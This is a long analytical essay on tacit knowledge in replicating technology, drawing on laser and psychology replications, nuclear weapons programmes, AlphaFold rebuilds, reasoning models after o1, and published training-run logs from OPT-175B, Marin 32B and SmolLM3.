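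Openness reduced the problem but did not remove it. One laboratory took part in large projects with detailed modern protocols, yet its manager still had to write to the people who wrote the protocols, or meet them by video, to clear things up. Some laboratory skills also needed practice. A research assistant copied her supervisor to learn how to be "strict and cold" enough to put participants under stress. The supervisor also had trainees go through the stressful procedure themselves.

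Brenninkmeijer and colleagues revise Collins on other points. Collins found that scientists repeat an experiment exactly only when they doubt it, but many of these psychologists wanted to strengthen a result or measure it more precisely. He also described scientists arguing over whether a repetition was competent once the results were in. The psychologists tried to settle this beforehand by registering their plans and their criteria for success. In one project across several laboratories, a long argument still followed over whether the result had replicated, even though everyone agreed on the data.

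This evidence is limited because the researchers were looking for Collins's themes, among others, and had no comparison group that worked without help from the original authors. It therefore does not show whether the replicators would have failed if nobody had answered their questions. The answers came largely in emails and calls, so most of the details missing from the written protocols could probably have been written down.

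If expertise matters a great deal, replications that require more of it should fail more often. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) reports this pattern in a large set of psychology replications. When the organizers had judged beforehand that a study needed at least moderate expertise, the effects found in the replications clustered around zero, with a few larger ones. Studies judged to need little expertise did not show this pattern. The analysis is preliminary, and the original findings of the more demanding studies may have been wrong more often.

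### A laser on a bench and a training run

A report on a training run can mislead as easily as a report on these experiments. It can make a setting look critical when a rough value would do, as with the electrodes, or mention a vital detail only in passing, as with the pork fat.

Unlike a laser, a training run is already code. Nobody could compare every property of two lasers, so the British group whose copy failed did not know where to look for the fault. Engineers can list every difference between two sets of files in seconds. If physicists could have copied the TEA laser like a file, the copy would have included the short wire, and nobody would have needed to know about inductance. Copying files passes on much of the unrecognized knowledge that Collins's physicists could get only by visiting.

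Copied code can give different results on different machines, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the answer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in model training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Thousands of chips that share a calculation may add in a different order each time, and the differences grow over a long run. They should usually have little effect on the quality of the finished model. A larger obstacle to copying is that code written for one company's chips and network may run slowly or not at all on another's, in which case someone has to rewrite it and make new choices.

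All this helps only a builder who has the files. Imitators of a fully open model are in a better position than any of Collins's laser builders, but imitators of a closed model have something like the early laser articles, which proved that the laser could be built and did little more. Most of the difference between the two cases comes from developers concealing information.

Trust also works differently for AI models, because anyone can use a leading model and see what it does. A rival does not need a week in the developer's office to believe that such a model can exist. But the rival can learn little from the model's performance about whether a particular published technique contributed to it. If a developer reports a large gain from a new data filter, and a second team tries the filter and sees no gain, that team must decide, like the Glasgow group, whether the claim or its own work is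 at fault. Checkhov could keep trying for days because each run took hours. A team whose runs take weeks on thousands of chips has to make most of its repeated attempts on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

Success is also harder to recognize in model training than with the laser, which either fired or did not. A flawed training run usually still produces a model that works, but less well than it might have. As with a low Q, the team cannot tell from the score alone what went wrong or how much better the result could have been.

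A team can copy a training run without learning to design one. The Glasgow physicist who went to Stanford showed that he had the skill by getting a high Q from a crystal grown elsewhere. A team that reruns someone else's training code has shown that the code works, but it does not yet know whether it can change the data or train a larger model and still get a good result. Doing so requires the judgement used to choose the original settings.

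## Case histories of rebuilding a rival's technology

The laser and the sapphire measurement each needed a few people and a room of equipment. A frontier model needs many specialists whose work has to fit together, so governments' attempts to rebuild one another's nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the countries that followed the United States had to reinvent the bomb more than copy it, even when they had the plans.

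Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins by contrasting documents, which anyone can copy, with skill, which a team has to develop again for itself if it lacks contact with skilled people. There is no reason to expect this to be easier the second time, and the team may end up with something different from the original even if it sets out to copy it.

### Bomb programmes that had the plans

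The pioneers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once there was enough nuclear material. In 1942 the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had assumed were simple practical matters.

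The Soviet Union began with a detailed description and diagram of the American bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to its intelligence service. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the project, chose to copy the American design because it seemed safer than the team's own. When he named 70 people he wanted for the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later recalled that his scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

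Besides plans, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain the "laborious Los Alamos work", but it did not. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. The British team had also intended to copy the American bomb, but built a different device because it judged the American way of preparing the bomb for flight to be unsafe.

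The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five best-documented programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact with people from an earlier successful programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
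| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Every later nuclear weapons programme took longer than the original. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon China had already tested, but Pakistan still needed several years to make it work.

### How much the dates can prove

Years are a poor measure of difficulty because the programmes had such different resources. Britain's weapons staff in 1952 was perhaps a third the size of the technical staff at Los Alamos in 1945, so its five years may have involved less total work than the Americans' three. Other parts of the British state also refused to release skilled people. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, which took up much of the time. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they cannot separate this time from the time spent on design, and they decline to quantify the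 difficulty of design. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), written for newspaper readers, they again attributed the Soviet delay to both the huge effort of making plutonium in a country devastated by war and the need for skills that Fuchs's documents could not supply.

Some of the knowledge the followers lacked was written down rather than tacit. The British had left their records at Los Alamos under an agreement with the Americans, so they had to repeat experiments to recover the numbers.

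The record of first tests also counts against the strongest version of the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing in the mid-1990s, found that the first test in every foreign programme they covered seems to have succeeded. The conspicuous failures in their account were at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon, and relations between the laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and it had no success until 1955. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. Its failures therefore show how little the files helped people attempting something new, but are weaker evidence about whether the files would have been enough for a copy.

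Interviews with about fifty people, most of them current or retired staff of the two American laboratories, provide more direct evidence. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based mostly on well-established physics. They still called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's measured strength was within 25% of it, and they insisted that the programs could not replace judgement, which people acquired by working beside experienced designers and seeing their own predictions fail. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress what only testing could teach, but neither colleagues who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgement. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees knew only sophisticated modern weapons, which leave less room for error than early ones.

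### From "uninvention" to delay

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. The textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to go through something like the original development.

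A later generation would still have substantial advantages in rebuilding the weapons. It would know that they had worked, and it could draw on neighbouring skills, especially those of the nuclear power industry. It might also find a shorter route, since every well-documented programme had aimed at a large modern arsenal and may have done more work than a single crude weapon required. MacKenzie and Spinardi end by comparing tacit knowledge to friction, which slows work down and might give other countries time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) widens the idea by treating disarmament as the dismantling of a whole system of materials, institutions and skills, with the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part.

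The historian Michael Aaron Dennis largely sets aside the idea of uninvention. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), a review for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he argues that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that this lack will rarely stop a determined country. He calls it a "show slower" instead of a show stopper. On this view, someone assessing a rival's progress would estimate how many months or years the missing skill will add, instead of asking whether the rival can do the work.

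Dennis also stresses that the delay shrinks with time. In the 1930s physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without hiring somebody from Berkeley. Today companies sell accelerators for use in factories. The standard method for copying DNA once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", but now it runs in a machine that any laboratory can buy. A delay that historians measured in 1950 may therefore be a poor guide to the delay for the same task decades later.

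Iraq's nuclear weapons programme suggests that purchased equipment helps less when the buyer lacks people who can use it. Iraq began in the mid-1970s, spent heavily, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought advanced instruments from companies in several Western countries. It still had no weapon when war ended the programme in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a shortage of skilled personnel, though in 1981 Israel had also bombed a reactor that may have been central to Iraq's plans.

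*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Instead they sent their own scientists to laboratories abroad, often for training in peaceful nuclear technology, and brought them back. Carrigan also describes a fault that destroyed a number of Iran's enrichment centrifuges. Its engineers probably took weeks to trace the fault to the way technicians handled the parts during assembly. As with the laser's missing details, one sentence of instructions would have been enough, but someone first had to know it was needed.

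### AlphaFold 2 from a conference talk

Rebuilding has sometimes gone much faster in artificial intelligence. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of the chain. In late 2020 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a competition to predict unpublished protein structures, where it was far more accurate than any other entry. DeepMind published its method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a university team published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, that was nearly as accurate.

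Besides the result itself, the team had DeepMind's conference description of AlphaFold 2 to work from. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features from that description. AlphaFold 2 took in raw comparisons of related proteins instead of statistics computed from them. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein. It adjusted the positions of atoms directly. Finally, DeepMind had trained all these parts together, from the final structure back to the input.

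DeepMind had not yet disclosed how the parts fitted together or the details of training. The university team tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network. Its first good version used two parallel tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances, and beat the team's earlier system. Adding a third track for positions in space improved it further. By 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the conference, RoseTTAFold was running in a continuous public test. Over the next five weeks, it outperformed the other servers in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins.

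This fits part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's account well. The university team reinvented what it could not copy and arrived at a different design. But it did so in months, and its paper shows no sign of help from inside DeepMind. The team also could not have trained on data generated by AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had not released the model.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On one measure with a maximum of 100%, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a published chart for *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Baek and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the limited memory of their chips, a different network design, and the days of computing that DeepMind had reportedly spent on individual predictions. Such differences could explain the gap without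 any tacit skill, although the paper does not rule out that tacit skill contributed.

Calling the group a "small academic team" is also a little misleading. It had come second to DeepMind at CASP14 and already ran a leading prediction system. Like DeepMind, it could train on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that laboratories around the world had spent decades measuring. Builders of language models have no comparable public substitute for the leading companies' private training data.

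### Rebuilding it with the code in hand

A different group, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), later set out to match AlphaFold 2 exactly in *OpenFold*. DeepMind had by then released the weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code or all of the training data, so the group wrote the missing code, rebuilt the data and trained a model from scratch. Their model averaged 0.911 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1 across nearly 200 test structures, compared with 0.913 for AlphaFold 2.

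The released files let the group find mistakes in a way that none of the laser builders or bomb programmes could. The group reproduced the network so precisely that OpenFold's and DeepMind's code could each run the other's weights. The tests that come with OpenFold's code run parts of both systems side by side, and for most parts they aim for outputs that differ by no more than 0.0001, so a builder can see which part is wrong. According to OpenFold's documentation, the group followed DeepMind's code where it disagreed with the journal article. A builder who had only the article would have unknowingly copied the discrepancies.

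The OpenFold group used DeepMind's published method for AlphaFold 2 but also trained on about 270,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, so OpenFold does not show that a published method is enough. DeepMind had generated similar examples with an earlier model of its own. The data paper *OpenProteinSet* explains that training everything from scratch would have cost too much, so the group used the finished AlphaFold 2.

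Matching DeepMind's model took longer than approaching it. RoseTTAFold had come close in about seven months without any code, whereas OpenFold was still in training for much of the 2022 competition, about a year after DeepMind's release. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different aims and resources, but OpenFold's own training run shows the same pattern. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 hours of chip time, while the whole run needed roughly 50,000 hours. Measuring only how quickly followers get near a leader would therefore miss most of the chip time needed to match it.

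The group also trained the model on smaller and smaller samples to test how sensitive the method was to its data. With only 1,000 protein chains, under 1% of the full set, the model scored 0.64. The original AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 competition. The two scores come from different test proteins, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from the design, which DeepMind could describe in a talk. If more of it had come from selecting and cleaning data, the university team would probably have found it much harder to follow.

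### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this by reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it used, but they had to find the tasks, graders and settings themselves.

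Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Even if this is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the full lag was longer than two weeks.

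The estimated gap in computing power between R1 and o1 is very weak evidence of how efficiently DeepSeek rediscovered the reasoning method. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4×10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many, 4×10²⁵, for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that the reasoning stage added relatively little. If so, the gap mostly reflects the computing power used to train two ordinary language models. The comparison also leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final one.

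DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, early in 2024, months before o1 appeared, so some of what looks like rapid copying may have been parallel work already well advanced. Other possible shortcuts are hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI notes that researchers gossip and change employers, and that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Neither point establishes that R1's builders had inside help or used o1's outputs, but the case is not a clean test of what a team can build from documents alone.

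Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese companies that follow the leaders, still spend far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from published work and gossip, they could presumably skip most of those experiments.

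### What an existence proof changes

In all these cases the followers knew that somebody had already succeeded. Such an existence proof gives a team a reason to persist. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a result is attainable at all. If it is, each attempt has a 10% chance of reaching it, and success would be worth 50 times the cost of an attempt. (All these figures are invented.) The first attempt is worth making, because its expected return is 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.5 times its cost. But each failure is also a reason to think that the result is out of reach. After n failures, the probability that it is attainable falls to

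P = (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7).

After six failures, the probability P that the result is attainable is about 0.19. Another attempt would return less than it costs on average, so the team should give up. Even if the result was attainable all along, the team had only a 47% chance of reaching it before stopping. Once a rival has demonstrated the result, P is 1 and each further attempt returns five times its cost on average. The team's skill and methods are unchanged, but it is now willing to keep trying, and twenty attempts would give it an 88% chance of success.

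The Glasgow physicists who measured the sapphire crystals had to trust that a high value existed, while nuclear programmes could rely on much more public evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet government moved from a modest research effort to an all-out programme after the Americans used the bomb in 1945. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could afford such a project, and China's in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might manage it too. Each demonstration influenced the people who controlled the money, who could not have judged a technical paper.

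A demonstration can also narrow the search. The Soviet team pursued fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, because it knew which ones had worked. If a recipe has 20 yes-or-no choices and a conference talk settles five of them, the number of possible versions falls from about a million to about 33,000. The real benefit may be larger or smaller than this suggests. Speakers tend to mention the choices they consider important, which helps if they are right. But they cannot mention what they don't realize they know, so some of the most important choices may be among the other 15.

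A rival's success should encourage a follower only so far, because it shows that the rival could do it with its own people, equipment and data. Iraq knew as well as everyone else that the technology could be built, but that was not enough. The 10% chance in the example assumes that the follower is competent to make the attempt. If it is not, twenty more tries may all fail, and the team may persist long after it should have stopped to hire or train somebody.

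### Cost, feedback and prior skill

Failures set the AI teams back less than they did the bomb programmes. A full nuclear test used up scarce material and months of preparation, although designers could test components with fewer resources. OpenFold's 1,500 hours of chip time would take about a day and a half on the 44-chip cluster that *OpenProteinSet* describes. That was enough to tell whether a change had done serious harm. Frontier language models need much more computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much as RoseTTAFold. R1's builders could try ideas on smaller models first, but the results might not carry over.

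Feedback was also faster and more specific than in nuclear weapons design. The protein teams could compare each prediction with a measured structure, and reinforcement learning on mathematics or code can use answers that a program checks in seconds. A nuclear test mostly gave designers the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, so they could predict the right total for the wrong reasons. During a voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958, some people at the American laboratories grew more confident in their computer models. A later test showed that the models had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

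Prior skill varied within the nuclear cases as well as between them and the AI cases. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare how long countries took to move from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, France eight and China three. The later countries had mostly been slower than the Americans to build an atomic bomb, but all except France were faster to move from there to a hydrogen bomb, when they already had experienced laboratories. It may also have helped that they knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had seriously doubted, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think this step depended less on tacit knowledge. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if general experience in a field can replace much of the contact with a particular rival.

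Such experience takes time to build. Dennis reports that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that they had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. He also points out that the first bomb's builders could not have had any experience of bombs, but brought a great deal of skill from neighbouring fields. Many had built amateur radios as boys and could solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults. The RoseTTAFold team and DeepSeek had more closely related experience, since both had been working on almost the same problem as the company they followed.

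These differences make it unsafe to apply the AlphaFold timetable to every AI laboratory. An experienced developer that sees a rival's new method, and can cheaply test its own version against checkable answers, may well catch up in months. A government or company that has money and chips but has never trained a large model is closer to Iraq's position. Even an experienced developer may be slow to reproduce an advance that appears only in very large runs or in work that is hard to grade.

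### The failures that nobody recorded

This evidence comes mainly from successes. MacKenzie and Spinardi's table of programmes lists only countries believed to have succeeded, and the details of Iraq's failure became known because international inspectors dismantled its programme after a war. AI companies that spent six months trying and failing to reproduce o1 had little reason to disclose it.

The missing failures could greatly change the conclusion. If four laboratories succeeded in building a reasoning model out of five that tried, the method was easy for competent teams to rediscover, but if forty tried, most lacked something important. The public would see the same four releases in either case, and the same short interval after o1. The interval is also biased, because slow teams may give up or switch to a published method before they finish. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described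 how it had trained the model, so a company still struggling in January 2025 could drop its own attempt and use DeepSeek's method.

A few successes also cannot show which piece of knowledge was decisive. Britain had former Los Alamos staff and took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. But the two countries differed in money, urgency and much else, so the extra year can't be attributed to staff experience. To learn how much a missing detail sets a project back, researchers need to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one, preferably within a single project where most other things stay the same.

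## Logs of open training runs

A few developers have published what went wrong during a training run as well as the final results. Meta did this early, in 2022, when it released its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The logbook contains more than a hundred pages of dated notes on broken machines and diverging losses, where most reports would have given only the planned settings. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate.

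Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024, goes further by publishing its plans, code and measurements while a run is still going. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes software that records every setting, code version and dataset so that anyone can retrace the work. The project also publishes unsuccessful experiments. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists tests of reformatted pages from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and reports no major improvement from any of them. Without that list, a builder with the same idea would have to repeat the test.

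### A recipe that failed at 32 billion parameters

Marin's first sizeable model had 8 billion parameters and matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). In 2025 the team scaled the same recipe up to 32 billion parameters. The project had one full-time engineer at the time, and the run started on chips that Google could take back at any moment. The team planned to start early, measure a great deal and change the recipe mid-run as evidence came in, according to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model.

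For about 70,000 steps the loss fell as expected, but it spiked much more often than in the 8B run or in a trial at 70 billion parameters. Percy Liang, who started Marin with David Hall, posted the curve publicly. Marin reported at the time that some people replied that the run was already doomed, others hedged, and some whom the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine. The team continued because the loss recovered quickly after each spike and the model was well ahead of their other models for the same amount of computation.

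The team tried to suppress the spikes. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every parameter, and the optimizer turns it into an update. Spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients, so at step 56,400 the team lowered the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, which was about the gradient's normal size. When that failed, they also shrank any update that exceeded the recent average by more than two standard deviations. Luca Soldaini, a researcher on the open OLMo models, suggested skipping such steps altogether, as OLMo's code did. These measures may have reduced the spikes but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps, which may have made the spikes worse.

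Around step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss jumped and did not settle back to its old level. The jump was tiny, but everyone had warned the team about jumps that don't recover. The team went back to a saved copy of the model and rebuilt the optimizer's history of recent updates, which helped for a few thousand steps. They also tried Muon, a newer optimizer, which looked good until the loss began to climb.

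The cure was a change to the model's design called QK-Norm. In the attention layers of a language model, each token has a query vector q, and each token it can look back at has a key vector k. The layer computes a score q·k/√d for each pair, where d is the number of entries in a vector, and gives each earlier token a weight proportional to e raised to its score. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get 73% and 27% of the weight. If the query and both keys grow fivefold, the scores become 50 and 25, and the first token gets practically everything. A small change in the parameters can then flip the result, which makes training unstable. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a length of √d before the layer compares them, so no score can exceed √d, or about 11.3 in Marin 32B. (The model can stretch the vectors again afterwards, but only through a small set of multipliers.)

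The team added QK-Norm at step 80,000, kept the weights it had already trained, and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value. The loss got worse at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or some 300 steps (the report from the time gives 6.5 billion tokens), and the spikes disappeared.

The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had both reported that QK-Norm made large models more stable, and Marin's engineers knew this. They thought they could do without it because the 8B run and trials at 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, and because Meta seemed to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. The retrospective attributes the decision to hubris, which is perhaps too harsh, since a careful outsider might have made the same choice on that evidence.

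Size alone does not explain the failure either, since the 70B trial had more than twice as many parameters and did not fail in the same way. The 32B run had processed more than two trillion tokens before the serious trouble began, so a shorter trial might have ended before it appeared. The 32B run also used batches of about 32 million tokens, compared with 4 to 12 million for the team's earlier test models. Marin has left open whether better-tuned settings would have made QK-Norm unnecessary.

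### A cached file and a weak shuffle

With the loss stable, the team trained to step 160,000 and began the cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls and the share of high-quality data rises. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored only 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, about 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with. It did much better on the same problems in a different layout.

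The team traced this to test.json, a file of GSM8K's test questions in one of the public maths collections in the training data. The engineers had already changed their code to drop the file, but the cluster still held an older copy of the data. Training on test answers normally raises a score. Marin attributes the fall to the leaked solutions lacking the tags that mark each calculation in the standard version, so the model assigned a very low probability to the tagged version. Anyone who checked the current code would have concluded that the test questions weren't in the data. A copy of a project's files can therefore mislead readers about a run unless it includes the data exactly as the cluster held it.

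Another fault appeared near step 190,000. The training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text did not change. That usually happens when engineers change the data, but nobody had. The team already suspected its shuffle, which chose the item for position x in the training order by the formula

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items and a has no factor in common with N. This uses every item exactly once, and the computer does not need to store the order. But it moves through the data in equal strides. If N is a million, a is 7 and b is 0, the first thousand items all come from the first 7,000. Where similar documents sit next to each other, the model gets long stretches of similar text. The team replaced the formula with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary form of x into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds.

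The engineers then returned to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with the new shuffle and different maths data. The table compares the two versions with OLMo 2 32B, which was the best fully open model at the time.

| Test (score in %) | First cooldown | Second cooldown | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
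| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

The team made both fixes at once, so nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed. It also added a collection of educational Python code partway through the second cooldown, which may explain much of the gain on HumanEval. Validation loss improved on every kind of text, which suggests the shuffle mattered, but the maths data had changed too. Separating the effects would take further cooldowns of 1.07 trillion tokens each.

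The team discarded the first cooldown, which had used the same number of tokens. As is normal, the finished model's official total of 6.4 trillion tokens excludes it. A budget for a similar model based only on that total would leave no room for such a mistake.

### One random seed in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for nearly a month. The team had already trained several generations of models and had tested the new design and data in runs of up to 100 billion tokens.

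Training speed collapsed within hours of the launch. The shared storage system was too full to hold all 24 terabytes of data and kept moving parts of it elsewhere. The team copied the data onto each machine, but the speed still dropped at intervals. It turned out that the program feeding data to the model built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, so short tests had hardly shown the problem. (The playbook prints the settings for the long and short test runs under each other's headings, so even this unusually frank account needs a careful reader.)

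The engineers switched to the program they had used for the previous model, and the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a shuffling bug from years earlier. The older program read long documents straight through, so one bad file of code could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and launched the run again.

Training then went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it was bigger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

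The team suspected tensor parallelism because it had already tested nearly everything else that differed between SmolLM3 and SmolLM2. This technique splits each large table of weights across several chips when a model does not fit on one. SmolLM3 needed two chips per copy, while SmolLM2 needed only one. To test the suspicion, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new recipe, once with the split and once without, and the split version had a consistently higher loss. It then found that both chips used the same random seed to set their starting weights, so the two parts of a split table started out identical instead of independently random. To fix this, the team added each chip's number to its seed.

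The team took a day to find and fix the bug after noticing the gap. They discarded the first trillion tokens of training and restarted, because they expected the flawed run to produce a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. The bug had not shown up in the loss curve, and they caught it because they had SmolLM2's scores from partway through its training. A team with no earlier run to compare against might well have finished the model without noticing.

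The parallelism bug may also have influenced the choice of optimizer in the published recipe. In earlier tests, Muon and another newer optimizer had reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW at 1 billion parameters but diverged more often at 3 billion, so the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face thinks the bug may have caused the divergence but has not confirmed it. Someone who copies SmolLM3's choice of AdamW may therefore be working around a bug that has since been fixed.

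### Sorting the failures

Collins devised his categories of tacit knowledge to describe what passes between an expert and a learner, but they also fit the knowledge these teams lacked in their own work.

| Episode | What was missing | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B's restarts | Details that most reports have no room for | Concealed |
| QK-Norm in Marin 32B | Whether this run needed a published technique | Mismatched salience |
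| Soldaini's tip | That one feature of OLMo's public code was worth copying | Mismatched salience |
| Marin's test file | That the cluster still held the old data | Unrecognized |
| Marin's shuffle | That neighbouring documents were ending up together | Unrecognized |
| SmolLM3's data index | That it grew with the planned length of the run | Unrecognized |
| SmolLM3's seeds | That two chips started from the same numbers | Unrecognized |
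| Advice on Marin's spikes | How to tell a harmless spike from a serious one | Ostensive, perhaps uncognized |

Each of these except the last takes only a sentence or two to write down, and somebody has now done so, which counts against the claim that such knowledge can't be written down. Some of it has even been built into software. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Marin's newer data pipeline, which looks for runs of 13 words that also occur in a test and deletes every document it flags. Builders who use the pipeline get this protection even if they have never heard of test.json.

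The logs give an inflated picture of how much engineering knowledge can be written down, because a fault is logged only after somebody has found and described it. An engineer who avoids a problem by instinct leaves no entry. Bugs that nobody finds aren't logged either, and the bug in SmolLM3's seeds was nearly missed. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate what share of a team's knowledge is unwritable. They do show that several expensive failures, of the kind people attribute to lack of experience, had short explanations.

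Publishing everything can also make important details hard to find. Marin's public record is now so large that Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) suggests that newcomers start with a program that answers questions about it. (Open Athena is the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers.) Someone who does not know what to ask may still miss the line that matters. This is why Soldaini's tip was useful even though OLMo's code was already public.

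### Which warnings to act on

The argument over Marin's spikes is the best evidence in these logs for a skill that people have but cannot explain, though it is weaker than it looks. Experienced engineers disagreed about the curve, whereas a shared skill should have led them to the same verdict, even if they could not give reasons. Those who predicted that the run would fail may have seen something the others missed, or they may have been lucky, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

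Marin's engineers now use QK-Norm from the start, so judging whether a loss spike will recover is less important. In Collins's terms, they have packaged that skill, though they still cannot say why some spikes recover and others do not.

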